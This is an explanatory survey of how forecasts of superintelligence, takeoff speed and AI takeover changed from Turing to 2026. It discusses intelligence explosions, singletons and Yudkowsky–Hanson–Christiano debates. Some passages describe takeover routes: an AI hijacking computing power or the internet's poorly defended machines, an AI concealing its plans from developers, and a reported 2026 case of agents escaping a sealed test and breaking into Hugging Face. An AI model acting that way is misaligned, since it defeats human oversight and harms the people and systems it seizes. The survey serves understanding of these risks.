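# How AI researchers' forecasts of superintelligence and of an AI takeover of the internet have changed, 1950 to 2026

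## What was forecast, and how the forecasts were gathered

Computer scientists have been forecasting since 1950 whether and when machines will surpass people, and what would follow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI programs might be able to take over the entire internet. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" in Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026). Several university computer scientists interviewed for CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* also doubted it.

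### Three separate questions

That exchange touches on three questions that people often treat as one. When, if ever, will machines greatly exceed human ability in every area? If they do, will one system (or its owner) hold the power, or will many? And could AI spread through computer networks beyond anyone's control, whether or not it is cleverer than people?

A forecaster can expect superintelligence to arrive late and still expect a program to take over much of the internet soon. Suppose a roboticist, Ana, thinks machines that outclass people are at least sixty years off, because she has spent her career watching robots fail to fold laundry. She expects a dozen firms and governments to build them within months of one another, so that none dominates. She also thinks that a fairly stupid program, good only at finding badly secured computers, could copy itself around the world by 2030 and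 prove impossible to clean up. If that happened, she would be right about the spread but would have almost no new evidence about her sixty-year forecast. Had she worked at a company that keeps its best model on a few guarded machines, she might have expected one company to build superintelligence in five years and never let it loose on a network.

The answers are slightly related. For example, someone who expects machine ability to rise sharply within days will find it easier to imagine a single winner.

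### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined *superintelligence* in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is far from meeting this definition.

Two other terms describe machines roughly level with people. *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, comes from surveys, and its wording has changed between them. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues asked about machines that outperform people at every task, which is a much higher bar. The two are easy to mix up. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, give the "every task" version in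 their summary and then attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to Grace's survey in their chapter on methods. (Language models drafted most of that review's prose, by its own account, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means roughly a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, but forecasters set the threshold differently. The standard in OpenAI's charter is "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Ryan Greenblatt requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive work. Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects rather than by comparison with people, as AI that brings about a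 change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Even with a fixed definition, a forecaster may be predicting when the first such system will exist in a laboratory, when it will reach ordinary products, or when it will visibly affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across whole sectors, though software spreads faster than electrical wiring did.

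In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described what people now call an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, and ability climbs rapidly. *Takeoff* is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense is very quick, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. Doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent. A two-year takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and could be slow or fast by Christiano's, depending on how the economy had grown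 beforehand. If the gains happened inside a laboratory that had not yet released anything, economic output might not change at all.

Bostrom used the word *singleton* for a world with one decision-making agent at the top, whether a machine, a firm or a government. In a *multipolar outcome*, many advanced AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power. In an *AI takeover*, one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs, and people cannot take it back. A government that ruled the world using perfectly obedient machines would be a singleton without an AI takeover.

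Writers on safety often say "loss of control" instead, a phrase with a broad meaning. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), applies it to systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could happen long before anything irreversible. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called the idea "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the phrase covers both a chatbot that gets round one of its own safety rules and a superintelligence that resists shutdown while gathering resources across the world. More recent writers treat loss of control as a matter of degree,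 whereas earlier ones mostly treated control as something people either have or lack. This affects comparisons between forecasts, because a researcher today may report a "loss of control" that an author of 2014 would not have recognised as one.

The *weights* of a model are the numbers that make it up after training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. An *agent* is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents as examples of such actions, all with little or no human oversight. *Self-replication* means that an AI system installs a working copy of itself on another machine. A *worm* is an older and simpler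 kind of program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help. A *botnet*, the subject of Amodei's warning, is a network of hijacked computers that someone runs for their own purposes.

### Where the forecasts come from

The record for the first decades is mostly essays and talks. In a 1951 speech quoted by CBS News, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Essays and talks let the reader follow the reasoning, but often, as here, they give no date that anyone could check. The famous ones are also a biased sample, and a history based on them will make researchers look more confident than they were. According to Sarma and colleagues, the optimism around the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, came from a few prominent people, while others such as Claude Shannon were much more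 cautious. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about the arrival of AI, they could not tell experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier ones that had failed.

Some essays contain a calculation. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when ordinary hardware would match it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, using the brain or the whole of evolution as a benchmark, and then projects when somebody could afford it. Readers can see the assumptions, which is an advantage over a hunch, but modest changes to the biological estimates change the projected date by decades.

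Tom Davidson tried a method that needs no theory of the brain. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success when all *n* attempts before it have failed. If each year since the Dartmouth workshop counts as one attempt at AGI, the 70 failures by 2026 give a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4 percent, for the following year. The cumulative chance reaches 50 percent after 71 years, in 2097. These results depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's own versions put the central date around the middle of the century, and as early as the 2030s once he allows for the rapid growth in computing power.

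In an interview, the interviewer chooses which questions to ask and which few sentences to print. But interviews include people who would never write an essay on the subject, and most of the academic doubt about Amodei's warning is on record only in interviews. The speaker's interests matter in both essays and interviews. The companies that invest most in AI often forecast the earliest dates, so their forecasts and their spending are not independent evidence for each other.

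Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of researchers, including those who are rarely quoted. Respondents usually give the year by which they see an even chance of some event, and the published figure is usually the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Small changes in wording can shift the median by decades. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two events that many readers would take to be the same. People who choose to work on AI may also be more hopeful about it than others. Armstrong and Sotala found, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they make the forecast.

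In an expert panel, the same people answer the same questions repeatedly, so a shift in the answers reflects changed minds rather than different respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel on AI. In the Delphi method, an older form of panel, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and revise their own. Discussion does not reliably produce agreement. In one tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate. A panel's median answer can also hide a wide spread. In 2025 the Institute's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven celebrated problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

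Anyone can forecast on platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, which score the forecasts or let people bet on them. These forecasts respond to news much faster than a yearly survey does, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions that have since closed. But closing a question about AGI requires a concrete test, which is nearly always narrower than the idea of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this alone probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. Bets that will not pay out for decades tie up money, so few people make them, and anyone with enough money and a reason to move the price can do so.

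None of these methods had a track record on AGI when the RAND review appeared in early 2026, because AGI, according to the review, had not yet arrived. Forecasts also influence what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a target that the whole industry planned around, and he called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A confident forecast of when AGI will arrive can attract money and talent in the same way.

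### Dates, conditions and warnings

A *dated forecast* names an event and a time, often with a probability. If the event is defined clearly enough, people can check whether it happened once the date has passed. But someone who gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2047 would not be proved wrong if it hadn't happened by then. Only a large number of such forecasts can show whether the probabilities were accurate.

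A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition holds. Amodei wrote in another essay that very powerful AI is likely to follow if "these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the regular improvements that developers get from adding computing power and data. Before judging his forecast, a critic has to check whether the laws continued.

A *warning* describes something that might happen, usually so that people will prevent it. Amodei's sentence about the internet is a warning. He called it "my worry" that a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, in an essay that urged companies to slow down. If the internet is still working in September 2027, that will not show whether he was right, because agents may have the ability without anyone having seen them use it, and companies may have acted on the warning. Warnings are very hard to score, and counting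 them as failed predictions is unfair to the people who made them.

Press reports tend to turn the other two kinds of forecast into dated ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the condition "If the exponential [progress] continues" from an earlier essay that Amodei published in January 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the essay, AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years. In September, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, kept "six to twelve months" in the headline but shortened it to half a year in the opening paragraph. Readers can check these reports against the original texts online, but a newspaper's version of a remark from the 1960s may be the only one that survives, and it may omit a condition that the speaker stated.

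### The machines the forecasters knew

In 1950 Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. No program existed then that could attempt it. From the mid-1950s to the 1970s, most AI consisted of *symbolic programs*, in which programmers wrote facts and rules as symbols and the computer searched through combinations of them. These programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, but they failed at perception and common sense, and the most visible early forecasts badly underestimated how hard both would be.

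*Expert systems* dominated AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into long lists of if-then rules. Companies and governments spent heavily on these systems, but the rules proved brittle and expensive to maintain, and funding collapsed in one of the field's "winters". Moravec made his hardware argument in 1998 and Kurzweil made his in 2005, after that collapse, when computers were getting faster at a dependable rate but progress in AI was irregular. That may be part of why both men based their forecasts on hardware.

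Developers train a *neural network* on examples instead of writing its rules. They run the examples through layers of simple connected units and adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network gives the right answers. The idea is as old as AI, but it became the dominant approach only after 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Large language models* are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. On an exam covering 57 subjects, on which human experts score about 90 percent, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020, and several models had passed 86 percent by 2024. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had 100 million users within two months.

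Agents are the most recent development. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to act as agents "in any coherent way". The research group METR tracks the length of task an agent can finish half the time, measured by how long it takes a human professional. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end, and METR's estimate for one model in December 2025 was nearly five hours. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so Amodei and his critics had a recent example when they argued in September about what a swarm of agents might do.

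## The view that one system will pull far ahead

Some forecasters expect one AI system, or the company or government that owns it, to become far more capable than all its rivals. Reasoning from the idea of an intelligence explosion, they argue that whoever first has a machine that designs AI better than people can will improve their AI faster than everyone else, and that their lead will grow until nobody can challenge it.

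The argument took more than sixty years to reach this form. Early writers claimed only that machines would pull ahead of people. Later writers added that one machine would also pull ahead of all the others, a claim that needs extra assumptions.

### Machines that design machines

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing argued that machines would eventually take control because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These machines would learn from experience, as a child does at school. But he spoke of machines in the plural, and his argument does not require one of them to redesign itself or surpass the others.

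The idea that machines could design better machines comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

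This definition assumes a machine far beyond people, and Good needed a reason to think that anyone would build one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with human-level intelligence would be a bad investment, but he thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He offered no calculation for the factor of two, and the step from human level to far beyond it has been disputed ever since.

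Good imagined the machine as a very large artificial neural network whose parts might communicate by tiny radio transmitters. A teacher would train it through rewards and corrections, and it would need to handle ordinary language with ease. This design is closer to a modern language model than to the symbolic programs of his day.

Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. This bears on whether one system would pull far ahead, because a machine that improves itself keeps the gains, whereas a newly designed successor could belong to anyone. Good worried about control and didn't discuss rival machines. He thought people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, but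 only if it was obedient enough to explain how they could stay in charge of it.

### Shorter and shorter cycles

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen. Computers might become intelligent in their own right, a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely connected to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

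Vinge based his argument about pace on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such mental tests at much higher speed would bring another jump of that size, and would use it partly to create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". He thought the human era might end within a month or two of the first breakthrough, or even within a day or two.

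Vinge also argued that governments would not prevent it. Every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single winner, because competition strong enough to defeat every ban would also give the leader rivals. Vinge did not resolve this tension, and he expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which might make it hard even to count them.

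Vinge also described how the runaway could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware design would then become too complex for people before machines could take it over, and progress would level off.

### Why the gains might stay in one place

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, made the fullest case that one system will pull far ahead in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that could read and rewrite its own algorithms.

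Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared a self-improving program to an investor who buys a bond. If the investor spends the interest, wealth grows by the same amount each year: *y* = *mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, wealth grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and so rises exponentially. Human researchers have improved computers while their own brains stayed the same, which is like spending the interest. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements is like an investor who reinvests it. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process would either stall or accelerate sharply. Progress at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

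The bond equation doesn't establish this. It gives a constant doubling time, which could be ten minutes or ten years depending on *m*, as one reader objected beneath the post. Another reader, Phil, pointed out that people would be doing most of the improving for years beforehand, and that the AI would still rely on them afterwards to build its parts. Yudkowsky's case depends more on particular events that could make growth jump:

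- **Computing power.** Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It then rents, or hijacks, ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if that makes its work only ten times faster, fifty years become five, and every later improvement benefits from the extra machines.
- **Insight.** At some point the AI understands the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Yudkowsky expected the steepest rise here.
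- **Serial speed.** Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Once someone knew how to make a computer think well, its thoughts might come much faster than a person's.

He declined to calculate how fast the takeoff would go because he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it means his forecast describes the shape of the curve without giving a rate that anyone could check.

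A fast takeoff would produce a single leader only if AI projects could not all share their improvements, which Yudkowsky argued was the case. If two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple, whatever they later learned about apples would in effect be in different languages. The AI projects of 2008 had incompatible designs, and their programmers could get raw data from elsewhere, but each program had to do its own learning. Changes to a program's code would be just as hard to transfer. An AI that could adapt another system's improvements to its own code would already understand AI theory, and he thought a takeoff would have begun somewhere by then.

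Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, since AIs of the same design might exchange what they had learned and a major new algorithm might be worth selling. Hanson thought that useful innovations would leak and accumulate across many firms. Computing power can't be shared in the same way as a good design, because two systems can't both have full use of the same processor. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky noted that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

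He also listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out, which few forecasters of the period did so plainly. One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stops. Another was an AI whose programmers push it past human level while its ability keeps rising smoothly, with no intelligence explosion. The last was a large population of specialised AIs that trade skills and advance together, none of them more competent overall than a person.

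Yudkowsky thought people would be in danger even if AIs shared improvements with each other, because nobody can install an upgrade in a biological brain. AIs could advance together and leave humanity behind, so evidence that no single system will pull far ahead is not by itself evidence against an AI takeover.

### From a lead to control

A company far ahead of its competitors may still be unable to stop them from catching up, and Bostrom's work on the singleton concerns how a lead might become permanent. Bostrom (1998) used the word on a mailing list, where he stressed that a singleton could contain many independent minds. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) described it as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else might also qualify as a singleton.

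Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He set no date, and his judgment covered every route to a singleton. In one route, an agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then uses its superior technology to keep others from catching up. Part of his evidence, the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nations and international bodies, had nothing to do with AI. His judgment therefore can't serve as an estimate of the chance that one AI will take over.

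A few months' lead may not be enough to overpower rivals. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, observed that military drones had barely disturbed the balance between the leading powers, because a country that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. He thought an intelligence explosion would be different, because it would speed up the development of every new capability. A state might run a secret crash programme to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to speed up its research. But the state would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons before those rivals caught up or struck first.

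In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He considered whether its holder would use it, since the United States did not turn itself into a world government in the four years after 1945 when it alone had atomic bombs. Bostrom pointed out that people in such a position may fear the risks, dislike the harm to people or disagree among themselves, and that a machine might not be held back by any of these. He also argued that the number of winners depends on how long the takeoff lasts, because many projects can go through a takeoff at the same time if it takes decades, but a second project is unlikely to overlap with the first if it takes days.

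### When does a lead grow?

*Superintelligence* gives a simple formula for the speed of a takeoff: d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. The rate at which a system's ability (*I*) improves equals the amount of skilled work that goes into improving it (*O*, which Bostrom called "optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve (*R*, or "recalcitrance"). At first, people do nearly all of this work. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system does most of it, so the amount of work rises as the system's ability rises.

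Suppose two projects are past the crossover and one is four months behind the other. Both start at an ability of 1 and need four months for their first doubling. Their progress after that depends on difficulty.

If difficulty stays the same, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. But its next doubling is also twice as large, from 2 to 4 rather than from 1 to 2, so each doubling still takes four months. At month 8 the leader is at 4 and the follower at 2, and at month 12 they are at 8 and 4. The leader stays exactly twice as capable as the follower, even though both systems are improving themselves.

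If difficulty halves whenever ability doubles, each doubling makes improvement four times as fast, because twice the effort is applied to half the difficulty. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before. The leader reaches 2 at month 4, 4 at month 6 and 8 at month 7. By month 7, the follower has been improving for only three months and has reached 1.6. In the formula, the leader's ability becomes infinite at month 8, just as the follower completes its first doubling. In reality, some physical limit would prevent this.

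If difficulty instead doubles whenever ability does, the added difficulty cancels out the extra effort. Ability then grows by the same amount each month, and the lead shrinks relative to the systems' ability. By month 28 the leader is at 8 and the follower at 7.

| Time needed for each doubling after the first | Leader at month 7 | Follower at month 7 | Leader's ability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
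| Twice as long as the last | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.6 times |
| Always four months | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2 times |
| Half as long as the last | 8 | 1.6 | 5 times |

So the conclusion depends on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter. Self-improvement alone does not guarantee that they will, because the systems in all three rows improve themselves. Bostrom gave some reasons why systems might be easy to improve around human level, such as that a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb everything on the internet. These reasons make a burst of progress plausible, but one system would pull far ahead only if the acceleration lasted.

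If the acceleration in the last row stopped at 8, the follower would reach 8 too, in month 11, but the leader would have had four months to turn its lead into control. If the follower could copy the leader's system after a one-month delay, it would be at 4 in month 7, and the leader would be only twice as capable instead of five times. The lead would still grow after that, but much later and from a smaller base. Nobody knows how much power over other people a fivefold advantage in "ability" would bring, since no one has a scale for measuring it.

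### The argument for language models

A large language model is not much like the self-editing program imagined in 2008, because its abilities lie in billions of weights that neither its developers nor the model can read like ordinary code. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* had expected a working AI to consist of a small, already well-optimised program and a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might not understand well enough to improve.

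People who hold this view today mostly apply it to a whole laboratory, which avoids the need for any single mind to understand itself. Many copies of a model write code, propose experiments and help to train the next model, which then does the same work better. The system that pulls ahead is a company's research operation, including its staff and computers, and the eventual winner could be the company, the government that controls it or the AI.

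The level of ability thought necessary to start an intelligence explosion has also fallen. Good assumed a machine far beyond any human. In *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky called that assumption "probably much too strong", because an explosion could start from a much lower level. The outline also distinguishes an explosion within one project from one across the whole economy. For language models, the usual threshold is the ability to do AI research about as well as current AI researchers, even if the model is bad at many other things.

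*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, forecasts that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists the dangers that could result, including autocracies that rely on AI and races to seize resources in space. It treats concentrated power as one danger of rapid progress, but its forecast doesn't depend on there being a single leader.

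*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows one fictional American company. At one stage the company runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any person, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human. The copies make the company's progress in algorithms only about fifty times faster, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

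Computing power might therefore keep doublings from getting shorter. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if the supply of chips stayed fixed and only the software improved. They argued that progress speeds up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles what the software can do with the same chips, and slows down if the gain is less than a doubling. This is the dividing line from the two-project example, in a form researchers can try to measure.

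Yudkowsky's reason for expecting the gains to stay in one place has weakened. Competing companies now train broadly similar neural networks on overlapping data, so a method that works for one will often work for another. A leader that wants to stay ahead has to keep its best model and methods inside the company or have more chips than anyone else. Bostrom's example of a machine that suddenly reads the whole internet is also less convincing now, because developers already train their models on much of that text.

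## The view that many systems will advance together

If a method that works for one AI company soon works for its competitors, many systems may improve at about the same time. Forecasters who expect this think no system will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Early versions of the view relied on competition between firms. Later versions hold that useful knowledge is too scattered for one machine to gather alone, or that general intelligence will first appear in a large group of programs, each quite limited.

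### Competing robot firms

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to catch up with people over four generations of about ten years each. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared the first generation, due between 2000 and 2010, to reptiles. The second would learn from its mistakes, the third would rehearse tasks in a simulated world, and the fourth, due between 2030 and 2040, would reason like people and design its own successors. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) forecast human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050, and he welcomed them as "children of our minds".

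In Moravec's 1993 essay, supercomputers at the factory do the hardest learning for each generation of robots, and about ten years later ordinary robots can do that learning on board, so ability spreads. But his figures give the factory machines a hundred times the computing power of the robots in each of the first three generations. Whoever owns the factories therefore keeps a large advantage, and power stays dispersed only if there are many owners.

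Moravec expected many systems to advance together. Fully automated companies would compete to invent products for human customers, and their research would also produce better robot researchers, so self-improvement would happen across a whole industry. People would no longer need to work, but they would keep the vote and live on taxes paid by the robot companies.

Moravec didn't trust competition alone to restrain these companies, so he wanted laws built into their software. Antitrust rules would make a company split up if it grew too large, and "police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one, by refusing to deal with it or by force. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in a database at Elon University, Charles Platt objected that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied, and he said everything would depend on how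 people created it. His forecast of many competing firms therefore depends partly on people writing good laws and enforcing them. He thought human laws would lose their power beyond Earth, where he expected machines to trade with their neighbours and sometimes absorb those that fell behind.

### Intelligence across a network

Vinge had suggested that a large computer network might "wake up". In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), the historian of technology George Dyson described how something similar might evolve. He drew on experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli ran in Princeton in 1953. Barricelli filled part of a computer's memory with numbers that could copy themselves only when different numbers were present. Numbers that formed cooperating groups survived, and some groups could repair themselves after he deleted digits at random.

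Dyson thought commercial software had grown in the same way. Instructions had combined into subroutines, and subroutines into programs and operating systems. Now that some programs could run on almost any machine, he expected them to form "higher-level structures distributed across the net". People who tested computers one at a time might miss this kind of intelligence, just as examining one neuron would not reveal a person's intelligence. He gave no date for this and no test of whether it had happened.

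Barricelli's experiments are mixed evidence for dispersion. Within a few hundred generations, a single primitive variety took over the whole memory and evolution stopped. Like Moravec, he had to build the diversity in, and he eventually kept several varieties going by using different rules in different regions and swapping numbers between separate runs. If a whole network came to act as one mind, with nothing above it, it would be a singleton even though it ran on millions of computers.

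### Many small pieces of knowledge

Robin Hanson's case against a single winner starts from how people acquire useful knowledge. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted an early version in a mailing-list reply. Hanson argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But the skill takes years of reading and experience, he said, which suggests that it consists of many little insights. Yudkowsky responded with research on evolution that challenged the idea of progress through many tiny mutations.

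Hanson argued in *Two draft papers*, a message from 2006, that for an isolated AI to win by collecting the little insights itself, its advantage in sharing knowledge among its parts "would have to be enormous". He pointed out that people already have this kind of advantage, since a person shares ideas within their own head far more easily and accurately than with anyone else. Yet one person innovates so slowly, compared with the whole economy, that most innovation comes from ideas people share with each other.

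This is a strong argument against isolation but a weaker one against secrecy. Suppose a company does a thousandth of the world's AI research. If it neither shares nor borrows ideas, it must become about a thousand times as productive to keep pace with everyone else. If it reads what others publish and hides its own results, it keeps pace easily, but it knows only a tenth of a percent more than its rivals. A company that did a third of all AI research would gain much more from the same secrecy. So Hanson's conclusion depends on research staying spread across many groups.

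In the 2008 debate, Hanson also appealed to earlier jumps in economic growth. Farming and industry each made economies grow much faster, and the new methods spread from the first groups to many others. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky gave an older counterexample, the human brain. It optimised faster than evolution, although an imaginary sceptic in the essay had argued from evolution's record that brains would also need millions of years. Other animals could not copy the human brain the way farmers copied their neighbours, so farming is the better guide if AI developers can copy one another's advances.

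Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be *brain emulations*. MIT Technology Review's *Human Legacies When Robots Rule the Earth* explains that engineers would make one by scanning a particular brain and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. Emulations could have bosses and colleagues, so a world full of them might look somewhat like an ordinary economy. But machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, so *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers Hanson's position less relevant. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, which modern language models don't need.

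As Hanson argued AI would, language models depend on a vast number of small pieces of knowledge, which millions of people wrote down. But contrary to his argument, a company can gather those pieces in a single training run, without trading for them one at a time.

### Slightly worse systems come first

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revived the case for gradual change without relying on brain emulations. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the economy. The label "slow" can mislead, because he expects AI to change the world sooner than do people who expect a sudden jump.

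Much of the argument is economic. Suppose a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of huge profits. Similarly, he expected developers to have systems that are mediocre at self-improvement before they have systems that are great at it.

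The usual objection is that chimpanzee brains are quite similar to human ones, yet chimpanzees have built nothing like a civilisation. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to build technology. AI developers do try to make each system useful, so he argued that they will build weak versions of general intelligence early if it is valuable.

A gradual takeoff makes a single winner less likely, but the length of the lead still matters. Suppose two rivals improve at the same steady rate and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles every four years, the leader is only 9 percent more capable. If it doubles every year, the leader is 41 percent more capable, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. A six-month lead that hardly mattered at the start of Christiano's takeoff could decide the outcome by the end.

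Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021. He accepted that a slightly worse system would nearly always come first, but denied that it would have nearly as much effect. As an example, he pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next and a tiny difference in design can determine whether the reaction grows or dies out. Over ten thousand generations, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows about 22,000-fold if each leads to 1.001.

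He thought that the slightly worse system might exist only hours or days before the decisive one, and that regulation and slow adoption would keep it from changing the economy in the meantime. An AI that could hide its plans only imperfectly might also wait to act on them, so its developers would see nothing unusual until a later version could hide its plans completely.

These examples show that Christiano's conclusion does not follow automatically from his premise, but not that AI has a threshold like a nuclear reactor's or that only one developer would cross it. If several companies are improving similar systems at a similar pace, they could all cross within a few weeks of one another. Even a sudden jump might then leave more than one winner, provided the first to cross could not stop the rest.

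### Services and patchworks

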